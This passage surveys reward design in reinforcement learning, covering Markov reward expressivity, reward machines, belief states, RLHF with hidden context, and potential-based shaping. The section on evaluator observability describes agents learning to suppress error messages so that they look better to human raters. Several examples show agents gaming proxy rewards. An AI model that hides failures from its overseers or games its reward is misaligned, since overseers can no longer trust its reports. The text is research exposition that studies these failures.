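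How much this matters depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the task is just one deterministic policy that needs no memory, a Markov reward can always express it by giving 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate reject this standard because training hardly ever finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. That is a good reason to care about the ranking, though perhaps not all of it, since most conceivable policies will never come up in training. They leave open how much one loses by using the closest Markov reward instead of the exact goal, which may matter more to a practitioner.

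Skalse and Abate also identify goals they call *modal*, such as "Always be able to get back to your charger", which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. In any one building, the designer can list the places the robot couldn't return from and attach a penalty to each, but that list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task's dependence on the environment is trivial.

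### Whether anyone can write the reward

The Markov Reward Theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing it. The algorithm sorts all single steps, and all steps repeated twice, from worst to best. For each one, it finds the gamble on the best and worst outcomes that the designer considers exactly as good, and it calculates the rewards and discounts from the odds in these gambles. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But a camera with a ten-by-ten grid of black-and-white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible images, and the designer would have to answer questions about each of them without contradicting herself.

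In practice, people set rewards by judgment, and they are poor at judging sums over time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes many failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards accumulate. One racing agent learned to circle through checkpoints for points and never finished the race. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a study by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still count as acceptable. Raising the penalty until the average is right is sound advice in principle, but specialists had missed by a factor of thousands.

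Recent work tries to make reward functions easier to write. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest choosing the function $f$ first and using their formula to derive the reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task, derives the outcomes that matter, and uses questions about preferences to narrow down their weights. The result is a weighted sum, so it can't express the non-linear trade-offs that Skalse and Abate describe unless the outcomes themselves encode them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks a finished reward by measuring how well its ranking of distributions over trajectories agrees with a person's. The measure is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

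All of these methods assume there are stable preferences to find. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with human judgments, notes that a minority of economists think preferences are too difficult to measure, because people have preferences about their own and each other's preferences. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7, like a word outside a language, means nothing by itself and acquires meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it stands for. Reinforcement learning has traditionally started from numerical rewards because they are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho leave open what would change if designers started from preferences instead, and how hard those preferences would be to describe and compute.

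## The case that varying reward means missing information

Suppose the coffee robot releases a cup at an occupied desk twice, earning +10 once and −20 once. One view is that, before averaging the rewards, the designer should check what the state description leaves out. If a loose grip explains the spill, averaging discards a fact the robot could have used. Those who favour maximising average reward instead treat the difference as chance and consider only the mean.

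The missing fact may be something that happened earlier, something the agent or the evaluator can't see, or who is judging. These omissions need different fixes, and some can't be fixed.

### What happened earlier

Suppose the robot shuttles between two desks forever, leaving either coffee or tea at each stop. Its choice of drink doesn't affect where it goes next. The people at the desks share their drinks, so the company wants one coffee and one tea per round and doesn't mind which desk gets which. A robot without memory has four deterministic policies, and two are acceptable: coffee at the first desk and tea at the second, or the reverse.

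Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a case with this structure to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the discounted number of visits to each desk. With a discount of 0.9 these are about 5.3 and 4.7, whatever the robot serves. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at the two desks, a policy's value is

$$V(\text{first drink}, \text{second drink}) = x_1\, r_1(\text{first drink}) + x_2\, r_2(\text{second drink})$$

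Now add up the values of the two acceptable policies. The sum contains each desk's reward for coffee and each desk's reward for tea exactly once, and so does the sum for the two unacceptable policies:

$$V(\text{coffee}, \text{tea}) + V(\text{tea}, \text{coffee}) = V(\text{coffee}, \text{coffee}) + V(\text{tea}, \text{tea})$$

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. A reward that makes the two acceptable policies tie for best makes all four tie.

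A designer who only needs acceptable behaviour can get around this impossibility by rewarding coffee at the first desk and tea at the second. That makes one acceptable policy optimal, but it ranks the other acceptable policy last, below serving only tea. The impossibility therefore matters when the reward must rank all the policies correctly, including those that arise during training.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For each acceptable policy, it computes the discounted number of times the agent will take each action in each state. Multiplying these numbers by the rewards and adding the results gives the policy's value, so every requirement on values becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm requires the acceptable policies to tie with one another and to beat, by a margin $\epsilon$,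 every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state, and it makes $\epsilon$ as large as possible. It can ignore all other policies because changing the action in one state at a time can always improve a bad policy into an optimal one, and those changes must pass through a policy already required to be worse than the acceptable ones. For the two desks, the largest possible $\epsilon$ is 0, so no suitable reward exists.

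To see how common such failures are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the failures aren't limited to contrived cases, but not how often a designer should expect them, because random sets of policies are not a sample of the goals people have.

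They also trained an agent in a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where it often slipped sideways. With a reward designed by the algorithm, it quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, both very cautious. The usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire favoured slightly different behaviour. The fast learning is not very surprising, because the designed reward already encodes what to do in every state.

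One way to express the two-desk task is to give the robot several rewards at once, each with a minimum total. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, works this out for the same example. Let tea earn +1 on one scale and −1 on another, let coffee earn 0 on both, and require totals of at least 2 and at least −8. Always serving tea then scores 10 and −10 and breaks the second limit, while always serving coffee scores 0 on both and breaks the first. The two acceptable policies stay within both limits, with about 5 and −5. Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can separate any set of good deterministic policies from any set of bad ones, unless a good policy and a bad one take the same actions in the same states equally often. (If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can tell them apart.)

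However, these limits apply to averages. A robot that tosses a coin at every desk also averages 5 and −5, so it satisfies the limits, even though it serves two of the same drink on half of its rounds.

Adding memory to the state works better here. If the state records the last drink, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the next drink is different. Both acceptable policies then earn 9, the coin-tosser averages 4.5, and a robot that always serves the same drink earns 0.

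### Reward machines

Adding the entire past to the state would make every history-dependent reward Markov, but the agent would almost never see the same state twice. A *reward machine* keeps only the part of the past that the reward depends on. It is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move.

Take the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office".

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
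|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | robot picks up coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | robot enters the office | finished | 1 |
| either | anything else | no change | 0 |

Suppose the robot enters the office, leaves, picks up coffee and enters the office again. The first entry matches no rule for the "no coffee" stage, so it earns 0 and the stage stays the same. Picking up the coffee also earns 0 but moves the machine to "has coffee". The second entry earns 1. A robot that observes only its location sees the same action in the same place earn 0 and then 1. Once the state includes the stage, the reward is Markov again.

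Tracking the stage of the task leaves the robot far fewer cases to learn about than tracking its past moves. In a building with 100 locations, there are 200 combinations of location and stage before the robot finishes, while a record of its last 20 moves in four directions could take about a trillion forms. The learning program can also use a single step to update its estimates for both stages. When the robot enters the office without coffee, the program can look up what the same step would have earned with coffee.

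Work on history-dependent rewards predates reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of such rewards, in 1996.

An ordinary reward machine gives fixed rewards, so it can't represent a task where the reward depends on both history and chance. Corazza and colleagues propose a stochastic version, which draws the reward for each move from that move's own probability distribution. In their example, an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and carry it to market without stepping into a trap. The agent earns nothing if it gets the order wrong and about 1 if it gets the order right, with some variation due to the purity of the ore and the market price.

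Their program infers the machine from experience by looking for the smallest one whose average rewards lie within a known margin of the observed rewards that contradicted its earlier guesses. When a new reward doesn't fit, the program first adjusts the machine's average rewards, and it searches for a new set of stages only if that fails. In the mining task, it reached the best policy faster than a method that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An older method, which assumes rewards have no noise, kept inferring larger machines to explain the fluctuations and ran out of time.

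That failure shows that a difference in reward isn't always a sign of a missing fact. The order of the agent's steps was worth recording, but no number of extra stages would have made the price predictable. Corazza and colleagues avoid this problem partly by assuming that the size of the noise is known and that the noise is too small to hide the differences between payouts. A designer who meets an unexplained reward for the first time may not be able to make either assumption.

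### What the agent cannot see

An agent faces *partial observability* when its observation fits more than one state. Suppose the robot's camera returns a black image. The corridor lights may be off, or the lens may be pressed against a cupboard. Driving forward earns +1 in a dark corridor and −10 against a cupboard, so the same action after the same image can earn either reward.

The standard remedy is a *belief state*, which lists the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has done and observed. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

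$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the agent is now, and the factor in front shifts the probability towards states where the observation was likely. Suppose the prediction gives 90% to a lit corridor, 8% to a dark one and 2% to the cupboard. A lit corridor never produces a black image, so after seeing one the robot believes there is an 80% chance it is in the dark corridor and a 20% chance it is in the cupboard. The expected reward for driving forward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$, so the robot does better to wait and earn 0.

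A belief state contains everything in the agent's history that helps predict what comes next. The expected reward therefore depends only on the belief and the action, which makes it Markov. The reward is still random, because the belief describes the agent's uncertainty without removing it. But the agent can use the belief to work out when information is worth a reduction in reward. For example, the robot might have a headlamp that reveals whether the way is clear but reduces the reward by 0.1 when used. By using the lamp and driving only when the corridor is empty, the robot can earn $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ on average.

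To compute beliefs exactly, the agent needs to know how often lights fail and what its camera shows in every state. It also has to plan over infinitely many possible beliefs rather than a finite list of states, which soon becomes impractical. Many systems instead use a neural network with some memory of past observations.

### What the evaluator cannot see

An agent that sees everything can still receive a misleading reward if the person who issues it sees less. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a model trained on their choices supplies the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it.

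They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she observes, and tends to prefer whichever run has the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns the return that a run *appears* to have, $G_{\text{obs}}$, in place of its true return $G$. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or 0 if it doesn't, and its *underestimation error* is the reverse. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the averages of these errors under a policy $\pi$, the policy's apparent value is

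$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the true value. Suppose training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is in fact worse. By this equation, the selected policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first change *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, which means sacrificing real value to make a good impression. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur whenever what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of the state. Neither definition requires any intention on the agent's part.

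In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns +1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there, with a total reward of 1, or hid a failure, with a total of −5. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely and so values this log at −2. Suppose also that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed.

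| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An open failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$, and a hidden one appears to be worth $-2$, so training selects the policy that hides errors.

A more suspicious evaluator would stop this particular trick. If she puts the probability of a hidden failure at 90%, she values the silent log at −4.4, which is worse than an open failure. But if only one attempt in ten succeeds, her suspicion creates a different problem. The agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but stopping always produces the silent log, which she values at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has a true value of −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore selects an agent that tries the installation even though it will probably fail, because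 the attempt shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, and it gets worse as the evaluator becomes more suspicious.

The obvious fix is to model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four test cases. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. A huge reward for one and a huge penalty for the other would therefore fit the data as well as the true values, however much feedback of the same kind was collected.

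*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of work. It describes standard RLHF as treating the evaluator's beliefs as accurate and hoping that works. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found strong evidence, in tests with real people rather than simulations, that models can learn to mislead their evaluators without being deliberately trained to. A more direct fix is to let the evaluation cover more of what happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to search the full record of the agent's actions for deception.

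### Who is judging

The cases so far involve one evaluator with one set of preferences. Real datasets pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following and even the day of the week.

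Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The numbers below are invented to show the effect. Each student compares pairs of answers and picks the one with the higher utility.

| Topic of answer | Utility to high-income students (70%) | Utility to low-income students (30%) | Mean utility | Average win rate |
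|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Campus life | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The grant answer has the highest mean utility, but it wins only 30% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The reward model would therefore put the grant answer last.

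Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that training ranks options by their average win rates in the data. Training adjusts each option's score until its predicted average win rate equals the actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every option. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can make the ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, in simple linear models, an answer every rater prefers can score below the alternative.

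The Borda count can put one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60% of the votes. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average win rate is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A, and B comes first. The rule favours answers that few people object to. That may suit a public assistant, but it also makes the outcome depend on which other answers are in the comparison.

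No other method can recover the mean utilities from the same data either. If low-income students valued the grant answer at 3 instead of 10, they would still make the same choices, but its mean utility would drop to 0.9 and the essay answer would have the highest mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context may not contain enough information to rank options by mean utility. They also show that win rates from pooled comparisons normally rank the options correctly if the hidden context scatters every option's utility in the same way. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because students disagree far more about the grant than about campus life.

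They propose a reward model that predicts a *distribution* of utilities for each answer, so that a wide spread flags answers on which raters differ. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

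| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the last two rows represents each answer's utility as probabilities over a fixed set of values. It also detected the mixture without any information about it. Differences between answers accounted for 63% of the variation in utility with only the helpfulness data and 53% with only the harmlessness data, but 41% with both. Predicting a distribution did not by itself improve resistance to jailbreaks, and the model did slightly worse than the standard one. The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of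 its distribution, which penalises any answer that would score very badly under either group of comparisons. These are scores from reward models, and the experiment did not train a chatbot on them.

Later work has measured how much pooling can cost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best achievable average utility with what a method achieves in the worst case. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ describe how reliably people choose the option they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, the best average utility can exceed what any method achieves by a factor of at least

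$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. Even so, the factor is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit when $\beta$ is large, and it can become exponentially bad when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which uses win rates between policies instead of computing a score, comes close to the limit.

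If half the answers favour A over B, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views. A single answer per person can't distinguish these populations, but Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

### When more information does not help

Knowing a missing fact helps the coffee robot only if it would change the robot's action, however much of the variation in reward the fact explains. At an occupied desk, releasing the cup earns 7 on average. A robot that could detect a loose grip beforehand would keep the cup in those cases and earn 0 instead of −20, which raises the average to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. A grip sensor would therefore add an average of 2 per handover. If the sensor lowers reward by more than that in other ways, for instance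 because the robot has to pause and annoys people, the designer should leave it out and accept the random reward.

Sometimes the missing fact doesn't exist yet, such as next week's ore price. People also tend to judge advice before acting on it, when its results don't exist yet. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one that Lang and colleagues study, because an evaluator who sees everything in a conversation may still mispredict what will follow from it. Showing her more of the conversation doesn't help, and waiting for the consequences makes every judgment slower and more expensive.

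Where the facts are available, the number of states grows quickly as more of them are recorded. Twenty yes-or-no facts multiply it by about a million, and without some way to generalise, the agent needs experience of each state. Giving better sensors to the agent but not to its evaluator can also widen the gap between what the two see, and the agent benefits from hiding an error only when such a gap exists.

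Disagreement between raters is the hardest case for this view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording or different values instead of mistakes. Accounting for who gave each rating no longer takes much data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people, then uses very few comparisons to find the right weights for a new person. For the college assistant, the best single answer has a mean utility of 3. Giving essay advice to high-income students and grant information to low-income ones would raise the mean to $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$, provided that students are willing to reveal what they need.

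That works because each student can have a different answer. But a rule about which dangerous questions the assistant should refuse has to be the same for everyone, since otherwise a person who wants a harmful answer could get it by claiming the right preferences. Even if the designer knew every rater's identity, and so knew exactly who disagrees about such a rule and by how much, the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each rater.

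## The case for building reward as a teaching signal

Suppose the coffee robot's designer has recorded every fact that matters and decided whose judgment counts. The reward is now exactly right, giving +10 when a cup reaches the person who ordered it and 0 otherwise. The robot may still learn nothing from it. If the route to the desk takes ten correct turns, with four possible directions at each, a robot that moves at random will complete it about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns 0, which gives the robot no basis for preferring one turn to another.

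An engineer needs a reward function that both specifies the task and makes it learnable. These aims can conflict, because a signal that helps an agent early in training may reward something other than the task.

A reward is *sparse* if it is 0 on almost every step and *dense* if it gives feedback on most steps. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes a simple learner that has a sparse reward and whose value estimates all stay at zero until its first complete success. If the coffee robot instead earned a small reward for each correct turn, it would need about four tries to find each turn and about forty to find all ten.

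Adding such hints is called *reward shaping*. In the standard arrangement, the agent trains on $R + F$, where $R$ is the task reward and $F$ is the hint, but its performance is still measured by $R$ alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

### When the hints pay better than the task

The best-known failure involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent that had to solve two problems at once: keeping the bicycle upright and riding it to a target 1,000 metres away. A beginner falls off long before it arrives, so a reward for arrival alone would teach it very little. They therefore tried rewarding progress towards the target, and the agent learned to ride in circles. On part of each circle it was heading for the target and earned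 reward, the rest of the circle cost it nothing, and it never arrived. (About twenty years later, researchers with better algorithms trained a single agent to balance and steer to a target without any shaping, so how much a reward has to teach depends partly on the learner.)

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

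OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where the researchers did not write the hints themselves. Most people think the goal of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

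Suppose the coffee robot is in a corridor with the desk at one end. Delivery earns 10 and ends the run, each step towards the desk earns +1, and each step away earns 0. The robot could step back and forth forever. In this loop it earns +1 every second step, and if rewards aren't discounted, its total grows without limit.

Discounting makes the total finite but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the robot is one step from the desk and $\gamma = 0.99$. Delivering the coffee earns $10 + 1 = 11$. Pacing earns 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, and so on:

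$$0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \cdots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 49.7$$

The best policy is therefore never to deliver. The designer could make delivery the better choice by raising its reward above about 49, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ the reward would have to be about 500. The total value of an endless series of small rewards grows with the weight the agent gives to the future.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

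Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. The hint for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted hints over a run that visits states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

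$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and every later term, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After $T$ steps, all that remains is

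$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run goes on. The hints therefore add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return whatever the agent does. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking, including which one is best, stays the same.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the desk, so it is 0 at the desk, −1 one step away and −2 two steps away. From one step away, with $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping to the desk earns a hint of $0.99 \times 0 + 1 = 1$, just as before. But stepping back now earns a hint of $0.99 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.98$, and returning earns $0.99 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.01$.

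| From one step away | Return with +1 for each step towards the desk | Return with the potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the coffee | 11 | 11 |
| Pace back and forth forever | about 49.7 | 1 |

Pacing still earns a small reward of $-0.98 + 0.99 \times 1.01 \approx 0.02$ per round trip, which adds up to 1 if the agent paces forever. But delivering the coffee also earns hints worth 1, plus 10 for the delivery. Bahrpeyma corrects a common statement of the theorem by noting that a loop can have a positive shaping reward but can't raise an agent's return relative to any other policy.

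Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a hint depends only on the state, action and next state, and isn't potential-based, it changes the best policy in some environment. Such a hint can still be safe in a particular environment. With a delivery reward of 100, the original +1 hint would do no damage in this corridor, because 101 is more than 49.7, but the designer would have to check again for every new building and discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that potential-based hints remain the only safe kind even when the designer has certain types of knowledge about how the environment works. Bahrpeyma describes broader safe classes, but they need extra assumptions about the hint or a larger state.

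### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task as written, even if the designer wrote the wrong task. In the boat race, the only reward written was the game's score. Even if OpenAI had added a potential that rose along the course, circling in the lagoon would have remained the best policy. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is fair if the task reward was for finishing the race, but nobody had written such a reward, and potential-based shaping could have helped only after somebody did.

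The potential at the end of a run also matters, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish when the run stops after a few steps. Suppose the robot can finish at either of two desks, and the designer gives one a potential of 5 and the other a potential of 0. The robot then receives a bonus unrelated to the task for choosing the first desk. Designers usually fix this by setting the potential to 0 wherever a run can end.

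The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. If the potential measures straight-line distance and a wall is in the way, the hints will lead the robot into a dead end. Going around the wall is still the best policy, but the robot may take longer to find it than it would without the hints.

Some simple learners store a separate value estimate for each state and action. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that training such a learner with these potential-based hints is equivalent to training it without them but starting each estimate at $\Phi(s)$ instead of 0. The two learners' estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate behaves identically in both cases. The hints therefore act as a first guess about which states are good, which experience then corrects. This fits Sutton and Barto's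 advice to put knowledge about how to do a task into the initial policy or initial values rather than the reward. However, the equivalence doesn't carry over automatically to neural networks.

Results in practice are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that several studies found faster learning, but mostly in grid worlds and other small problems, while most successful robotics projects used direct hints with no guarantee. In one grid-world experiment in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, an automatic method of potential-based shaping slightly destabilised learning, and the agent settled on a policy that wasn't the best. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will reach it.

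The ideal potential is the optimal value $V_*(s)$, the return that the best policy would get from that state. The average shaped reward for an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V_*(s')\big] - V_*(s)$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent could act perfectly by looking only at its next reward. But a designer who knew $V_*$ would already have solved the problem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this ideal as a guide for rewarding the individual steps of a mathematical proof. The potential should rise with each valid step and collapse at the first error. Because the true value is unknown, the method has no formal guarantee.

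### Rewards for a limited learner

If an agent can't plan well, the best reward for it may not be the designer's objective. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made this argument in 2009, which is why they separated the agent's reward function from the fitness function the designer uses to judge it. A perfect learner with unlimited time would do best with the fitness function as its reward, but a limited learner may score higher on the fitness function when it trains on a different reward.

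Suppose a coffee robot considers only its next reward, and its designer cares only about deliveries, which earn 10 each. Picking up coffee earns nothing immediately, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to standing still. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for picking up coffee, the robot starts doing so, which makes deliveries possible.

With the same reward, a robot that plans far ahead does worse by the designer's standard than a weaker planner. If a full delivery round takes 30 steps, the robot earns $11/30 \approx 0.37$ per step by delivering. Repeatedly picking up a cup and putting it down takes two steps each time and earns 0.5 per step, so the robot never delivers anything.

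A similar problem may have arisen in evolution. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that evolutionary biologists use this idea to explain why desires for food and play seem to be innate, although they serve reproduction only indirectly. An animal would starve if it had to learn how eating helps it reproduce before it wanted food.

The argument is a good reason for designers to reward intermediate steps, but it also means that each reward is designed for a particular learning algorithm. If someone later replaces that algorithm with a better one, the old reward may no longer be suitable.

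### Confusing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a reward function gives reward for the means as well as the end. As Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, a chess player cares about protecting the queen only as a means to winning. A position with a safe queen has a high value, meaning high expected future reward, but it should earn no reward itself.

Their three-state example fits the coffee robot well. The robot waits for an order, earning a reward of 0, and on each step an order arrives with a small probability $\epsilon$. It can then join the queue at the coffee machine, for a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay in the queue or make the delivery for a large reward $M$, after which it has to wait for the next order.

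When $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one in the queue and one on the delivery. A robot that always delivers earns $(20 - 1)/102 \approx 0.19$ per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the designer thinks of queueing as progress and gives it +1 instead of −1. A robot that always delivers would then earn $(20 + 1)/102 \approx 0.21$ per step, while a robot that stays in the queue forever would earn 1. Training therefore favours the second robot, even though it earns −1 per step under the designer's true reward, the worst possible average.

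Much smaller errors can have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of the state, adjusted for the best average reward. The proxy $\hat r$ is correct when $\beta = 0$. With the numbers above, staying in the queue becomes the best policy under the proxy once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06, so a mix of 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to cause the error. They prove that any fixed $\beta$ above 0 leads to the worst possible result if deliveries are valuable enough and orders are rare enough.

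Potential-based shaping can use the same $V_*$ without causing this failure. The faulty reward function rewards the robot for every step it spends in a promising state. Potential-based shaping adds reward when the robot enters the state and subtracts it when the robot leaves, so standing in the queue earns almost nothing.

People who never write a reward function can introduce the same error when they compare clips of an agent's behaviour. The standard method assumes they judge each clip by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues assume people also count what they expect to happen afterwards, which seems realistic. If a clip ends with the robot in the queue, the viewer expects a delivery soon and rates the clip highly. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward is the value function plus a constant when people compare single steps from the same starting state and there are enough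 comparisons to link all the states. In the queue example, this learned reward leads to the worst policy. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still lead to severe failure.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a reward learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which suggests that people had approved of the climb because it led to the key.

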